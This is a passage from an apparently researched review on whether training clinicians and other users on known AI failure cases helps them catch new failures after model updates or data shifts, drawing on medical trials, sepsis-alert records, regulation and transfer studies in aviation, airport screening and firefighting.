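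The participants learnt from quick feedback in an artificial task, so the experiment does not show how large the effect would be among professionals. Doctors may use their own expertise to catch some of the new errors, even if they know nothing about the update. But they often learn that a reading was wrong only months later, if at all, so their outdated trust could last much longer than it does in an experiment.

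### New explanations and new language models

An update can change a model's explanations as well as its answers. In *Watch Out For Updates*, Xinru Wang and Ming Yin (2023) ran randomised experiments on two kinds of decision, varying how similar the explanations were before and after the update. Changes in the explanations did not affect how readily people adopted the AI's recommendations, but they could affect how much people said they trusted the model and how satisfied they were with it.

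In these experiments, a strange new explanation apparently did not alert people that the model had changed and that its answers needed more checking. As in the spacecraft studies, trust and behaviour did not always change together. A hospital that only asked its staff whether they trusted the updated software could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about how they use it.

Language models make the problem more common, because suppliers often replace them, sometimes under the same name. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task, so a user who had learnt in March which model to trust with prime numbers would have been wrong by June. The task is narrow, and both models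 are now old.

In *MUSCLE*, Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) studied what they call negative flips, cases that a model got right before an update and its replacement gets wrong. They found them across a range of tasks and language models, even when developers adapted the old and new models to a task in the same way. An additional training step reduced negative flips by up to 40%, for example in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

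Neither of these language-model studies tested whether users noticed the changes. They counted changed answers, so they show that lessons about particular questions can go out of date, but not how much harm follows. Potts and Sudhof compared broad kinds of failure in conversations and found that the mix was stable across models. Both results can be true, because invented facts can remain a similar share of failures even when their subjects change.

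### A signal that something has changed

Some of these results support an objection to failure-case training itself. Perhaps people need a signal that the old errors are no longer a good guide more than they need a better memory for those errors. If a notice about Update B had led the trained reader in the example to check every image, she would have missed nothing. In Chiang and Yin's 2021 experiment, knowing that the model might be weak on some data was enough to reduce people's overreliance, without any list of errors.

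The argument is stronger if people fail to adjust by themselves. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues study predictions on ordinary cases and on outliers, which are cases unlike the AI's training data. They hypothesise that people's corrections to the AI are too similar across the two, when they should be larger on outliers. For example, if a sales forecast needs no correction on a normal day and 20 more units on a festival day, someone who adds eight units every day makes the normal forecasts eight units too high and leaves the festival forecast 12 units too low. With a warning on outliers and an endorsement on ordinary cases, people would know when to correct the forecast more and when to leave it alone.

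Such a warning requires software that recognises unfamiliar data. Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, tested several detectors on three health models. A skin-lesion classifier was 92% accurate on data like its training data and 74% accurate on another set of skin images. The accuracy of a lung-sound classifier fell from 79% to 2% on recordings from a different stethoscope. The skin-lesion classifier also labelled every photograph of a face it was given as a vascular lesion. The detectors separated familiar from unfamiliar data with over 95% accuracy in most cases.

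Park and colleagues then turned the detector's output into a confidence score and showed it to users. The score helped participants act on results with high scores and disregard those with low ones. This is promising, but the detector recognised the unfamiliar data, so the study provides no evidence that people could do so themselves. Participants also said they were more willing to base medical decisions on the models when they saw the score. The paper mainly concerns consumers who use health apps, and a doctor with other evidence about the patient might treat the score differently.

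A low score means that the input is unusual, not that the answer is wrong. The skin model was still right on 74% of the other set of skin images. If the detector gave all of those images low scores and users disregarded every result, they would reject almost three correct answers for each wrong one. The same policy would work very well for the lung sounds.

False warnings also make the detectors less useful. Two of the detectors use a threshold at which about 5% of familiar cases trigger a warning. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 skin images come from an unfamiliar source and the detector flags 19 of them. It would also flag about 49 of the 980 familiar images, so fewer than a third of its warnings would point to unfamiliar data. If flagged and unflagged images from the same source had the same error rate, the warnings would cover only about nine of the model's 83 errors. Most of the errors would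 be on familiar data because there is much more of it.

A detector for unfamiliar data will not reveal every update either. In the Update B example, the images stay the same and only the software's answers change, so the supplier would have to announce the new version and ideally say which cases the old one got right and the new one gets wrong. If such notices arrive every two weeks, readers may start to ignore them.

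McKinley, Brau and Aloysius studied how people adjust an algorithm's forecasts, in a laboratory and in the field. In both settings, users changed their adjustments when they saw the algorithm perform badly or improve, and they reacted more strongly to poor performance if the forecasts came from AI. But forecasters eventually learn what the sales were, whereas a radiologist may never find out about a missed nodule. A forecaster can also lose faith in an algorithm without knowing which of its next forecasts will be wrong.

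Signals and failure-case training could also work together, with signals prompting people to verify and training teaching them how. An experiment could test this by giving some participants the training, others a notice of the update, others both, and the rest neither. All of them would then use a new version that errs where the old one was reliable. If the training helped only with the notice, the trainees would have learnt a skill they didn't think to use unprompted. If the training did harm only without the notice, the cause would probably be outdated trust in the old model's strengths.

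## Clinicians in trials and in practice

Most participants in the experiments on changed data and updated models were laypeople. Clinicians know much more about the decisions they make, so they might notice that an unfamiliar AI error makes no medical sense, even if their AI training didn't cover it. Recent trials show how much wrong advice worsens the decisions of physicians who have had AI training, but not how much it would have worsened them without the training.

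### Trained physicians and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate an LLM's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional resources.

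Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. Graders who did not know which advice a physician had received gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps. They gave the most points for the choice of the most likely diagnosis, which they also scored separately.

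| Average score | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups of physicians did equally well on those cases, the whole loss came from the other three and averaged about 28 points on the reasoning score there. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice was probably larger. But some of the loss may have come from the cases without errors, if physicians who noticed an error in one case then distrusted good advice in others.

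Because everyone had taken the course, the trial shows that harm remains after training, not what training adds. Sánchez makes the same point and warns against reading the result as evidence that training is ineffective. To measure the protection, researchers would need untrained physicians as well:

protection from training = (loss from wrong advice without training) − (loss from wrong advice with training)

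The trial measured only how much trained physicians lost, which was 14 points. The course gave no protection if untrained physicians would also have lost 14 points, but it halved the harm if they would have lost 28. Neither the registration nor the trial's abstract lists the failure types that the course taught, so they can't be used to sort the planted errors into taught and novel ones.

A related trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, measured the benefit of an LLM rather than the harm. The 58 trained physicians who completed it scored an average of 71.4% with access to an LLM and 42.6% with conventional resources only. The LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so they did not benefit from some of its good answers. This trial also lacked an untrained group.

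A trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, does little to fill that gap. It did not include training, and access to GPT-4 barely helped its 50 physicians, who had a median score of 76% with it and 74% without. But comparing the two trials reveals little about the effect of training, because the physicians without an LLM scored 74% in this trial and 42.6% in the other, so the participants or the cases must have differed a great deal.

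A course on AI errors may also fail to address one reason physicians follow bad advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice harmed their diagnoses to a similar extent under both labels. If physicians follow bad advice mainly because they are unsure of the answer, teaching them an AI's typical mistakes will help less than improving their medical knowledge.

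### Courses built on AI errors

Medical educators have begun to use AI mistakes as teaching material. The American College of Radiology proposes that hospitals collect their AI's misreadings in a library for residents. In one suggested exercise, residents review brain scans on which the AI flagged a haemorrhage, decide whether they agree, and explain why. This could teach them to recognise false alarms, but a set of only flagged scans contains no haemorrhages that the AI missed. As in the spacecraft experiments, residents might learn to check only one of the AI's functions, in this case its alarms, and not look for haemorrhages on scans it leaves unflagged.

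*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* recommends teaching young pathologists about AI's limitations early, because they are the most vulnerable to overreliance. It also recommends following up with them, which would show whether the lessons last. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then worked with a chatbot on diagnosis.

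In *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025) asked final-year students to judge GPT-3.5's answers to ten clinical scenarios and to say which parts of their earlier education had helped. Five of the answers were wrong. Ordinary medical teaching isn't tied to any type of AI failure, so any help it gives should carry over to new types. But students' reports of what helped can't establish what caused them to recognise an error.

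Interest in such training far exceeds the evidence for it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Training or onboarding appeared as a condition for success in 35 of them, and 14 proposed better training so that clinicians understand what an AI can do and how it fails. Some studies that gave clinicians targeted training reported better diagnoses and more appropriate reliance on the AI, especially among novices. That training covered how to use the tools and interpret their explanations and uncertainty, so it was broader than training on failure cases.

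The review also reports that in some studies, clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw the AI make errors, even though it was still performing as well as expected. A course that shows one error after another could have the same effect. Strong and colleagues found that only six of the 57 studies that measured trust used calibration metrics, such as how often people trusted the AI appropriately. The others used measures such as questionnaires, interviews, or how often clinicians followed the advice, which can't always show whether a clinician has become more discerning or only more suspicious.

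None of these studies tested whether clinicians who had seen failure cases were better at catching new types of failure than clinicians who had not, so they can't be used to estimate the transfer ratio for clinicians. The best available evidence still comes from laboratory studies of engineering students and online workers.

### Warnings and accuracy cues

Studies comparing simple warnings with no warning have had mixed results. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had received a warning later reported noticing errors in the AI's results, but so did 81.6% of those who had not, so awareness of errors was already common without a warning. The two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly.

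Warnings may have even less effect on people who are already sceptical. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* describes a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students received feedback on their diagnoses that the researchers attributed to ChatGPT. Standard warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong did not meaningfully change the students' diagnostic behaviour. The students gave the feedback less weight than people usually give to advice, and Kıyak and colleagues suggest that further warnings have little effect when credibility is already that low.

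Telling physicians which answers to doubt may work better than telling them to be careful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. It again used six cases, three of them with planted errors, this time in recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. One group saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light colour and an accuracy rating derived from three LLMs of different families. The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

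Such a cue could help with novel failures, since the physician doesn't need to know what kind of error to look for. However, the researchers planted the errors themselves, so the LLMs that rated the recommendations had no particular reason to make the same errors. Several models might all misread an ambiguous case, and the light would be green when it should be red. Everyone in this trial had also received AI training, so the trial tested the cues, not the training.

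### How new failures reach a hospital

Planted errors are convenient for a trial, but unfamiliar errors in a hospital usually follow a change in the hospital or the software. New scanners, new patients, model updates and new record systems can all cause them. For example, a new record system may store a blood test under a different name, so a prediction model no longer finds the result and treats it as missing.

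Medical practice can change too. Challen and colleagues give the example of a drug that regulators withdraw for safety reasons. A model trained on old prescriptions may keep recommending it because it has no data on the alternative. A change of setting doesn't always cause new failures, though. They also mention a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients that worked when researchers tested it in a community hospital.

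Zech and colleagues (2018) documented one such failure in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained a model on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

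The model had probably learnt to use the hospital as a clue to pneumonia. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the NIH, and a similar model could identify almost perfectly which institution an image came from. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would have given an AUC of 0.861 without any medical information. This shortcut didn't work in Indiana. The researchers discovered the problem by comparing the model's answers with existing diagnoses for thousands of patients. A radiologist in Indiana looking at single images would have seen mistakes, but little to suggest that the model had relied on the source of the image.

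Changing a record system can also make a model fail. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019), Nestor and colleagues used years of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital that had changed its system. Models that predicted deaths from the old records did much worse on the new ones. Grouping measurements by medical meaning instead of by each system's labels prevented much of the loss. Here too, researchers found the failure by analysing stored data, and nobody tested whether a clinician at the bedside would have recognised it.

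### Sepsis alerts and who noticed them

The COVID-19 pandemic produced a failure that staff could notice more easily. Many American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model's daily alerts rose by 43% between the three weeks before the first COVID-19 cases and the three weeks after, although the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%. Alerts per patient therefore rose to about 2.2 times their earlier level.

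The increase doesn't prove that the extra alerts were wrong, because COVID-19 patients were often very ill and some did have sepsis. But Samuel Finlayson and colleagues report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the University of Michigan's hospital judged many of its alerts to be spurious. The pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The hospital's AI oversight committee switched the model off in April 2020. The increase in alerts was visible as it happened, without a statistical study, but acting on it required an organisation with the authority to switch the model off.

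The same model had a less visible weakness. Sánchez describes an external validation covering 38,455 hospital stays, which tested the model on patients who were not in the data used to develop it. The model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Hundreds of hospitals were using it routinely before any independent evaluation, and its poor performance had gone unrecognised.

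By a rough calculation from the published figures, about 66 patients had sepsis in every 1,000 hospital stays. The model issued correct alerts for about 22 of them and false alarms for about 159 other patients. Nurses and doctors could notice the false alarms and get annoyed by them, but the 44 missed cases produced no alert, and staff who diagnosed one independently had no reason to connect it with the others.

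Even false alarms are hard to judge one at a time. Suppose a nurse sees ten alerts a week and the share that are correct falls from 24% to 12%. The nurse would see at most one correct alert in about 27% of weeks before the change and 66% of weeks after it, so one bad week is weak evidence that the alerts have become less accurate. A hospital that checked 1,000 alerts from each period would find about 240 correct ones before the change and 120 after it, a difference too large to plausibly be chance.

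Failure-case training doesn't solve this problem, because it teaches people to judge individual cases, and a fall in the model's average performance only becomes clear across many. But staff who recognise one unfamiliar error can report it, and the hospital can look for others like it. Sánchez proposes that hospitals study whether the rate at which clinicians disagree with or override an AI could serve as a safety indicator. Nobody has validated this idea, and it would work best for errors that clinicians recognise, since a new failure that misleads everyone produces no overrides.

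Measuring errors is harder than counting alerts because someone has to establish the right answers. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes an audit that checks whether clinicians and an LLM make errors on the same cases. Hospitals can do this only where they have a reliable reference diagnosis, and repeating the audit after every change will be hardest where suppliers update their models often. The paper also cites evidence that breast lesions that are difficult for radiologists are difficult for AI. Where both tend to miss the same cases, a radiologist checking the AI's work will catch fewer of its mistakes than you would expect from their separate accuracy rates. In the review by Strong and colleagues, only six of the 140 studies proposed monitoring AI systems in use for a decline in performance.

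### Teaching what causes the failures

Hospitals often know what is about to change, even if they can't predict the errors that will follow. This is the best argument for teaching clinicians the causes of AI failures as well as examples of them. A clinician who knows that software can misread images from an unfamiliar machine can watch for many different errors when a new machine arrives.

Finlayson and colleagues wrote a short guide of this kind for clinicians. They divide the causes of dataset shift, their term for distribution shift, into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. They describe how clinicians might recognise each one and what can be done about it. The table applies the three kinds of change to the invented hospital with the chest X-ray software.

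| Kind of change | Invented example | What a reader might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | The hospital buys a portable X-ray machine that processes images differently | The software marks far more images from one machine than from the others |
| Population and setting | The hospital opens a clinic for retired miners | Marks keep appearing on old scars in the lungs |
| Behaviour | Doctors start to order X-rays for patients with milder symptoms | More of the marks turn out to be harmless |

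Finlayson and colleagues advise clinicians to watch for disagreement between the AI's output and their own judgement, and to ask whether their practice or patients have recently changed. They also stress that vigilant clinicians need a technical team to investigate. A strange result may be an ordinary error that the software has always made, and one case usually isn't enough for a clinician to tell.

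The advice suits some shifts better than others. Anyone at the invented hospital could see that a new machine had arrived, but the pneumonia model's reliance on the hospital clue would have been hard to suspect without an analysis. Watching for disagreement also requires readers to form an independent opinion, which an experienced radiologist can do more reliably than a resident. And if readers learn that every change in the hospital could cause errors, they may be suspicious so often that they reject much correct AI advice.

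Finlayson and colleagues offered their guide as expert advice and did not test it on clinicians. The closest test is Chiang and Yin's study of a tutorial about one weakness of machine learning. The tutorial helped laypeople who were already good at the task, which is encouraging for clinicians, but it was a brief online exercise, and working on a hospital ward is very different.

A planned equipment change would allow a more realistic test. Before a new X-ray machine came into use, researchers could randomly assign readers to a course on the software's known errors, a course on the causes of errors, or a control session of equal length. They would then need to wait some weeks before giving everyone the same images from the new machine, including some that the software had misread in ways neither course had shown. If only the course on causes raised readers' sensitivity (*d′*) to those errors,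 hospitals would have a good reason to prefer it.

### What regulators require after an update

American and European rules both provide for changes to medical AI after it goes into use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some future changes in advance, as part of a predetermined change control plan. Once it has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's final guidance on these plans, published in December 2024, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks.

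The guidance also recommends telling users that the device has such a plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use, and then informing them of the changes made. It isn't legally binding and doesn't call for users to practise on the new version's errors. In the earlier chest X-ray example, an announcement that accuracy had improved from 80% to 90% could accurately describe both updates, although one of them introduced errors exactly where the trained reader had learnt to trust the software.

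Testing the software alone would not reveal this problem. Strong and colleagues point out that the FDA's separate principles on transparency emphasise how well the human and the AI perform as a team. For an update, this would mean giving the new version to people who know the old one and measuring whether they catch the new version's errors. A manufacturer that tested only new users could miss the harm that outdated knowledge does.

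The European Union's AI Act comes closer to describing the ability to catch novel failures. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies and unexpected performance, remain aware of automation bias, and override the output. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital could reasonably conclude that an update with different weaknesses calls for new training, but neither article explicitly requires it or specifies how to check whether staff can recognise unexpected errors.

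These duties do not yet apply to hospitals. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amendments postpone the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

A separate provision on AI literacy, Article 4, took effect in February 2025. It originally required organisations that supply or use AI to do their best to ensure that their staff understood it well enough, given the staff's existing knowledge and the setting. In the amendments it proposed in November 2025, the European Commission sought to replace this duty with one for governments and the Commission to encourage training in AI literacy. Neither wording mentions failure cases or retraining after an update. A general course like the one in Qazi and colleagues' trial could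 plausibly satisfy the original duty, even though the physicians who took that course still followed many of the planted errors.

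## Transfer of training in aviation, screening and other fields

Researchers have tested whether training helps people with problems it did not cover more often in aviation, airport security and firefighting than in medicine. Participants dealt with failing engines, hidden knives and badly managed fires, not AI errors, so the results apply to training on AI failures only to the extent that the tasks are similar. In some studies, people learnt little that helped with problems they had not practised. In others, organising the practice differently seems to have helped them apply what they learnt to new problems.

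### Rehearsed emergencies in an unfamiliar form

Airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how well this prepares them by putting 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic 747 simulator. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies happened as they do in training. When the same emergencies happened in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

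The pilots had practised all of these emergencies, so the experiment tested new cases of taught failures rather than new kinds of failure. That makes the result more worrying for failure-case training. If professionals can fail to recognise a rehearsed problem because it looks different or comes at an unexpected time, a chest X-ray reader might pass the course's final test on nipple shadows and still accept one on a busy night shift. But the tasks differ. Most AI users don't have to act quickly and under stress, as pilots do. On the other hand, a failing aircraft usually behaves strangely, while a wrong answer from an AI can look exactly like a right one.

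Real flights have shown the same difficulty. Before Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, its crew lost their airspeed readings and could not understand what was happening. Ice on the sensors causes this kind of loss, and at least 13 other crews of similar Airbus aircraft had experienced it. Four of those crews did not recognise the problem, two mistook it for another, and none connected it with the correct response.

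Hancock, Cruit and colleagues argue in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (2022), a review funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration, that adding more drills may not solve this. Advanced aircraft can be in too many different states for anyone to write a procedure for each, so pilots also need to solve problems flexibly. Hancock and colleagues expect unexpected events to become rarer and more varied as automation improves. In the terms used for AI errors, coverage would fall even as the total number of failures fell, as happened with the hypothetical chest X-ray software after its update.

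### Practised knives and new knives

*Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening* (McCarley, Kramer and colleagues, 2004) reports the clearest measurements of how much a visual skill transfers. In a simulated baggage check, 16 young adults who were not professional screeners searched X-ray images of cluttered bags for knives. Each person completed five sessions of 300 images, and one image in five contained a knife. The first four sessions used one set of four knives, and the last used another set that looked different. Participants learnt after every image whether they had been right.

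| Measure | First session | Fourth session, same knives | Fifth session, new knives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knives found | 71% | 80% | 76% |
| Knives found once the person had looked at them | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Knives that the person looked at | 69% | 66% | 69% |
| False alarms | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Time to find a knife | 1.9 seconds | 1.1 seconds | 1.3 seconds |

Practice raised the share of knives found by 9 percentage points for the practised set and 5 for the new set, which would be a transfer ratio of about 0.56. False alarms did not increase, so people had not simply become more suspicious. On the researchers' measure, sensitivity fell from the fourth session to the fifth but stayed above its first-session level, and both differences were statistically significant.

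The ratio is probably higher than a hospital could expect, because all the targets were knives, which makes this near transfer, and the researchers had told participants that the new ones would look different. The same 89 bags were also used as backgrounds throughout, so each person saw each bag about 17 times. Some of the gain on new knives may have come from knowing the bags, and a control group that practised on the same bags without knives would have shown how much. In another simulated baggage check, accuracy rose while the images repeated and dropped sharply when unfamiliar targets from the same categories appeared.

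Finding a knife without help from software is most like catching an omission error. The task is less informative about commission errors, but the eye-tracking results are relevant to both. Participants became better at recognising the knives they looked at, but no more likely to look at them. Similarly, some students in the spacecraft experiments opened the right readings but did not take them in.

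McCarley and colleagues concluded that training should concentrate on recognition and use targets that are as varied as possible. Kramer told the Illinois News Bureau that screeners need relatively broad training because terrorists are creative. The experiment did not test this advice, because everyone practised on four similar knives.

### Varied and unpredictable practice

A flight simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology compared varied practice with uniform practice. Its 20 airline pilots flew a light aircraft with two propellers, a type largely unfamiliar to them. All practised the same failures in 14 short runs. In some runs an engine failed, which pulls the aircraft to one side, and in others the rudder failed.

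The ten pilots in the control group knew which failure was coming and practised it several times under almost identical conditions. For the other ten, the researchers varied the timing of the failure, the side it affected and the wind, and alternated the kinds of failure. Before the first run of each pair, these pilots knew only that something would go wrong. They took longer than the control group to identify the failures during practice.

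The main test combined the practised failures in a new way. At a different airport, one engine slowly lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised controlling the aircraft after each failure, but not landing it in this condition. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the control group (p = 0.002). Four pilots in the control group lost control in the air. The pilots with varied practice also found the events easier to understand.

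Before this test, all the pilots faced a failure unrelated to their practice. After take-off, the speed indicator began to read too low, and the error grew by one knot every second. Pilots could detect the error by comparing the reading with the aircraft's angle, its rate of climb or its speed over the ground. This was the part of the experiment most like catching an AI's error, because a machine gave wrong information that the pilot could check against independent evidence.

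Here the two groups did not differ significantly. The pilots who identified the problem took 118 seconds on average after varied practice and 136 seconds after uniform practice (p = 0.262). The researchers had expected no difference, and used the test to check that one group was not better at coping with surprises in general. This comparison is the more interesting one for failure-case training. Varied practice greatly helped the pilots apply what they had learnt in a new situation, but there is no clear sign that it helped with a different kind of failure. However, with nine usable times in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with varied practice making pilots anywhere from 15 seconds slower to 51 seconds faster.

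The main result also needs some caution because the groups were small, the pilots practised for only about half an hour, and the test followed soon afterwards. To balance the groups, the researchers moved three pilots with extra qualifications into the control group, which should have made the result they found less likely. The experiment had no group without practice, so it gives no transfer ratio.

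Two explanations for the benefit seem plausible. When the irrelevant details change from one run to the next, learners can more easily notice what stays the same, in this case how engine power, speed and the controls affect each other. Pilots who don't know what will fail also have to work out the cause before responding, so they practise diagnosis too. Geven similarly says that ordinary drills leave out practice in recognising an emergency in its many forms. The Delft researchers changed variation and predictability together, so their experiment can't show which mattered.

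### Learning from one's own errors

In error management training, people are meant to learn from their own mistakes. Those learning a computer program, for example, get only basic information about it and then attempt difficult tasks on their own. The instructor tells them that errors are useful and reminds them to think about each one, but does not help them correct it.

Keith and Frese, in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (2008), combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants that compared this method with other training. Some of the comparison groups followed step-by-step instructions, and others explored freely without encouragement to make errors. To put the studies on one scale, the researchers expressed each result as Cohen's *d*:

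*d* = (average score after error management training − average score after the other training) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

| Studies | Number of studies | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24 | 0.44 |
| Measured performance during training | 4 | −0.15 (not significant) |
| Measured performance after training | 20 | 0.56 |
| Tested tasks like those in training | 13 | 0.20 |
| Tested tasks that required new solutions | 11 | 0.80 |

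If scores follow a normal curve, the average person with error management training did better than about 79% of the comparison group on tasks unlike those in training (*d* = 0.80), and better than about 58% on tasks similar to them (*d* = 0.20). The advantage was much larger on the dissimilar tasks, which is unusual in research on transfer.

The two figures can't be read as a transfer ratio of 4, because the comparison groups had also received training, often in exactly the procedure that the familiar tasks required, so they were hard to beat on those tasks. None of the studies compared error management training with no training. The larger figure is also less reliable because it comes from smaller studies, with about 49 participants on average compared with 127 for the familiar tasks. The two sets of studies may have differed in other ways.

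This evidence has several limits when applied to AI errors. In 21 of the 24 studies, people learnt to use software or search databases, and none measured performance at work. Participants also made the errors themselves, whereas in failure-case training the machine makes them. The two methods are most alike when an instructor plants a wrong output and the trainee accepts it, because the trainee has then made an error too. Reading a list of the AI's weak spots is much less similar.

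Lack of feedback may be a bigger obstacle. Someone who inserts a table in the wrong place in a document can see the mistake on the screen. The average *d* was 0.56 for tasks that made errors easy to see and 0.19 for tasks that did not, although the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.08). In a study of database searching, where beginners often can't tell whether they have found the right records, guided training did much better (*d* = −0.73). An AI's errors are usually more like a wrong search result than a misplaced table. A course would therefore have to tell trainees which outputs were wrong, even if it let them struggle first.

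The proposed explanation is that errors make people stop and think about their own approach. In an experiment with 55 students learning a computer program, Keith and Frese found evidence that error management training improves people's ability to control frustration after a mistake and to plan, monitor and revise their own work (metacognition). Neither skill depends on a particular kind of error, so both could help with unfamiliar ones. Checking whether there is good reason to accept an answer is also a form of monitoring, but the studies did not measure whether people became better at judging a machine's answers.

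Performance during training was a poor guide to the training's value, as it had been for the Delft pilots. Keith and Frese cite a 1979 experiment by John Shea and Robyn Morgan in which people learnt three movements either one at a time or in random order. Those who practised in random order did worse during practice but better on a new movement task. A hospital that judged a course on failure cases by how smoothly trainees got through it might choose the version that transfers less.

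### Learning from other people's errors

Most failure-case training shows trainees errors that misled somebody else. *Using 'war stories' to train for adaptive performance* (Joung, Hesketh and Neal, 2006) tested the nearest equivalent on 59 experienced firefighters who were training to take command at fires. They read case studies based on real events. One group's case studies included mistakes by the commander and their severe consequences, while the other group's showed the commander handling the same incidents without error.

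Both groups then worked on new scenarios. According to Keith and Frese, the firefighters who had read about errors identified more of the problems in how the new incidents were managed. Bledow, Carette and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from others' failures*, report that these firefighters also proposed better courses of action. Joung and colleagues themselves say only that the results give "some support" to the idea that people learn more from others' errors than from others' successes.

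This study resembles failure-case training. The participants were professionals, they learnt from cases rather than their own mistakes, and finding problems in somebody else's decisions is similar to finding errors in an AI's advice. The control group read about the same incidents, so the difference must come from the errors. But doing better on new scenarios is not necessarily transfer to new kinds of failure, because a new scenario may contain a familiar type of error. For example, a commander may underestimate the resources needed at a warehouse fire in training and at a ship fire in the test.

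Bledow and colleagues ran a similar experiment with management training. Participants heard stories of success or failure that conveyed the same lessons. In one story, the owner of a new coffee shop either pays for market research and opens in the city centre, or skips the research, opens near a university whose students can't afford the coffee, and goes out of business. People who heard the failure stories thought more about them and applied the lessons more on a later task, especially if they already regarded failures as a chance to learn. The later task required the same lessons as the stories, so the experiment did not test whether people could recognise failures with other causes.

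They also cite a study of 71 heart and chest surgeons that covered more than 6,500 procedures over ten years. The death rate among a surgeon's patients fell more after colleagues' failures than after colleagues' successes. This is encouraging because it comes from real work, but the researchers did not decide which surgeons saw which failures, so something else may have contributed to the improvement.

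How much a case helps may depend on whether the trainee remembers it as an example or learns a rule from it. *An examination of learning processes during critical incident training*, by Neal, Godley and colleagues, distinguishes these two kinds of learning. The users in the account by Mozannar and colleagues learn examples. Comparing cases may help people find a rule, as it did with the tumour problem, but the firefighting study did not vary whether people compared cases, so it does not show how much comparison would add.

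### Recognising text from a newer model

One study has tested how well people detect AI writing when the AI changes. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer (2025) asked people to read 300 English non-fiction articles and decide whether a person or an AI had written each one. People who often used LLMs for writing were very good at this, even without training or feedback, while people who rarely used them did little better than guessing. When five frequent users voted on each article, the majority was wrong about only one of the 300. The articles included some by o1-pro, a model OpenAI had recently released, and some that a model had paraphrased or rewritten to hide the signs of AI.

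The skills these users had learnt from earlier models therefore still worked on a newer one and on text designed to mislead them. This goes beyond the onboarding experiments, where the model stayed the same. But recognising AI text is different from recognising AI errors, and an article written by an AI may be entirely correct. Signs of AI authorship, such as favourite words and a predictable structure, run through a whole article, so readers have many chances to notice them, while an error may be one wrong number in a well-written paragraph.

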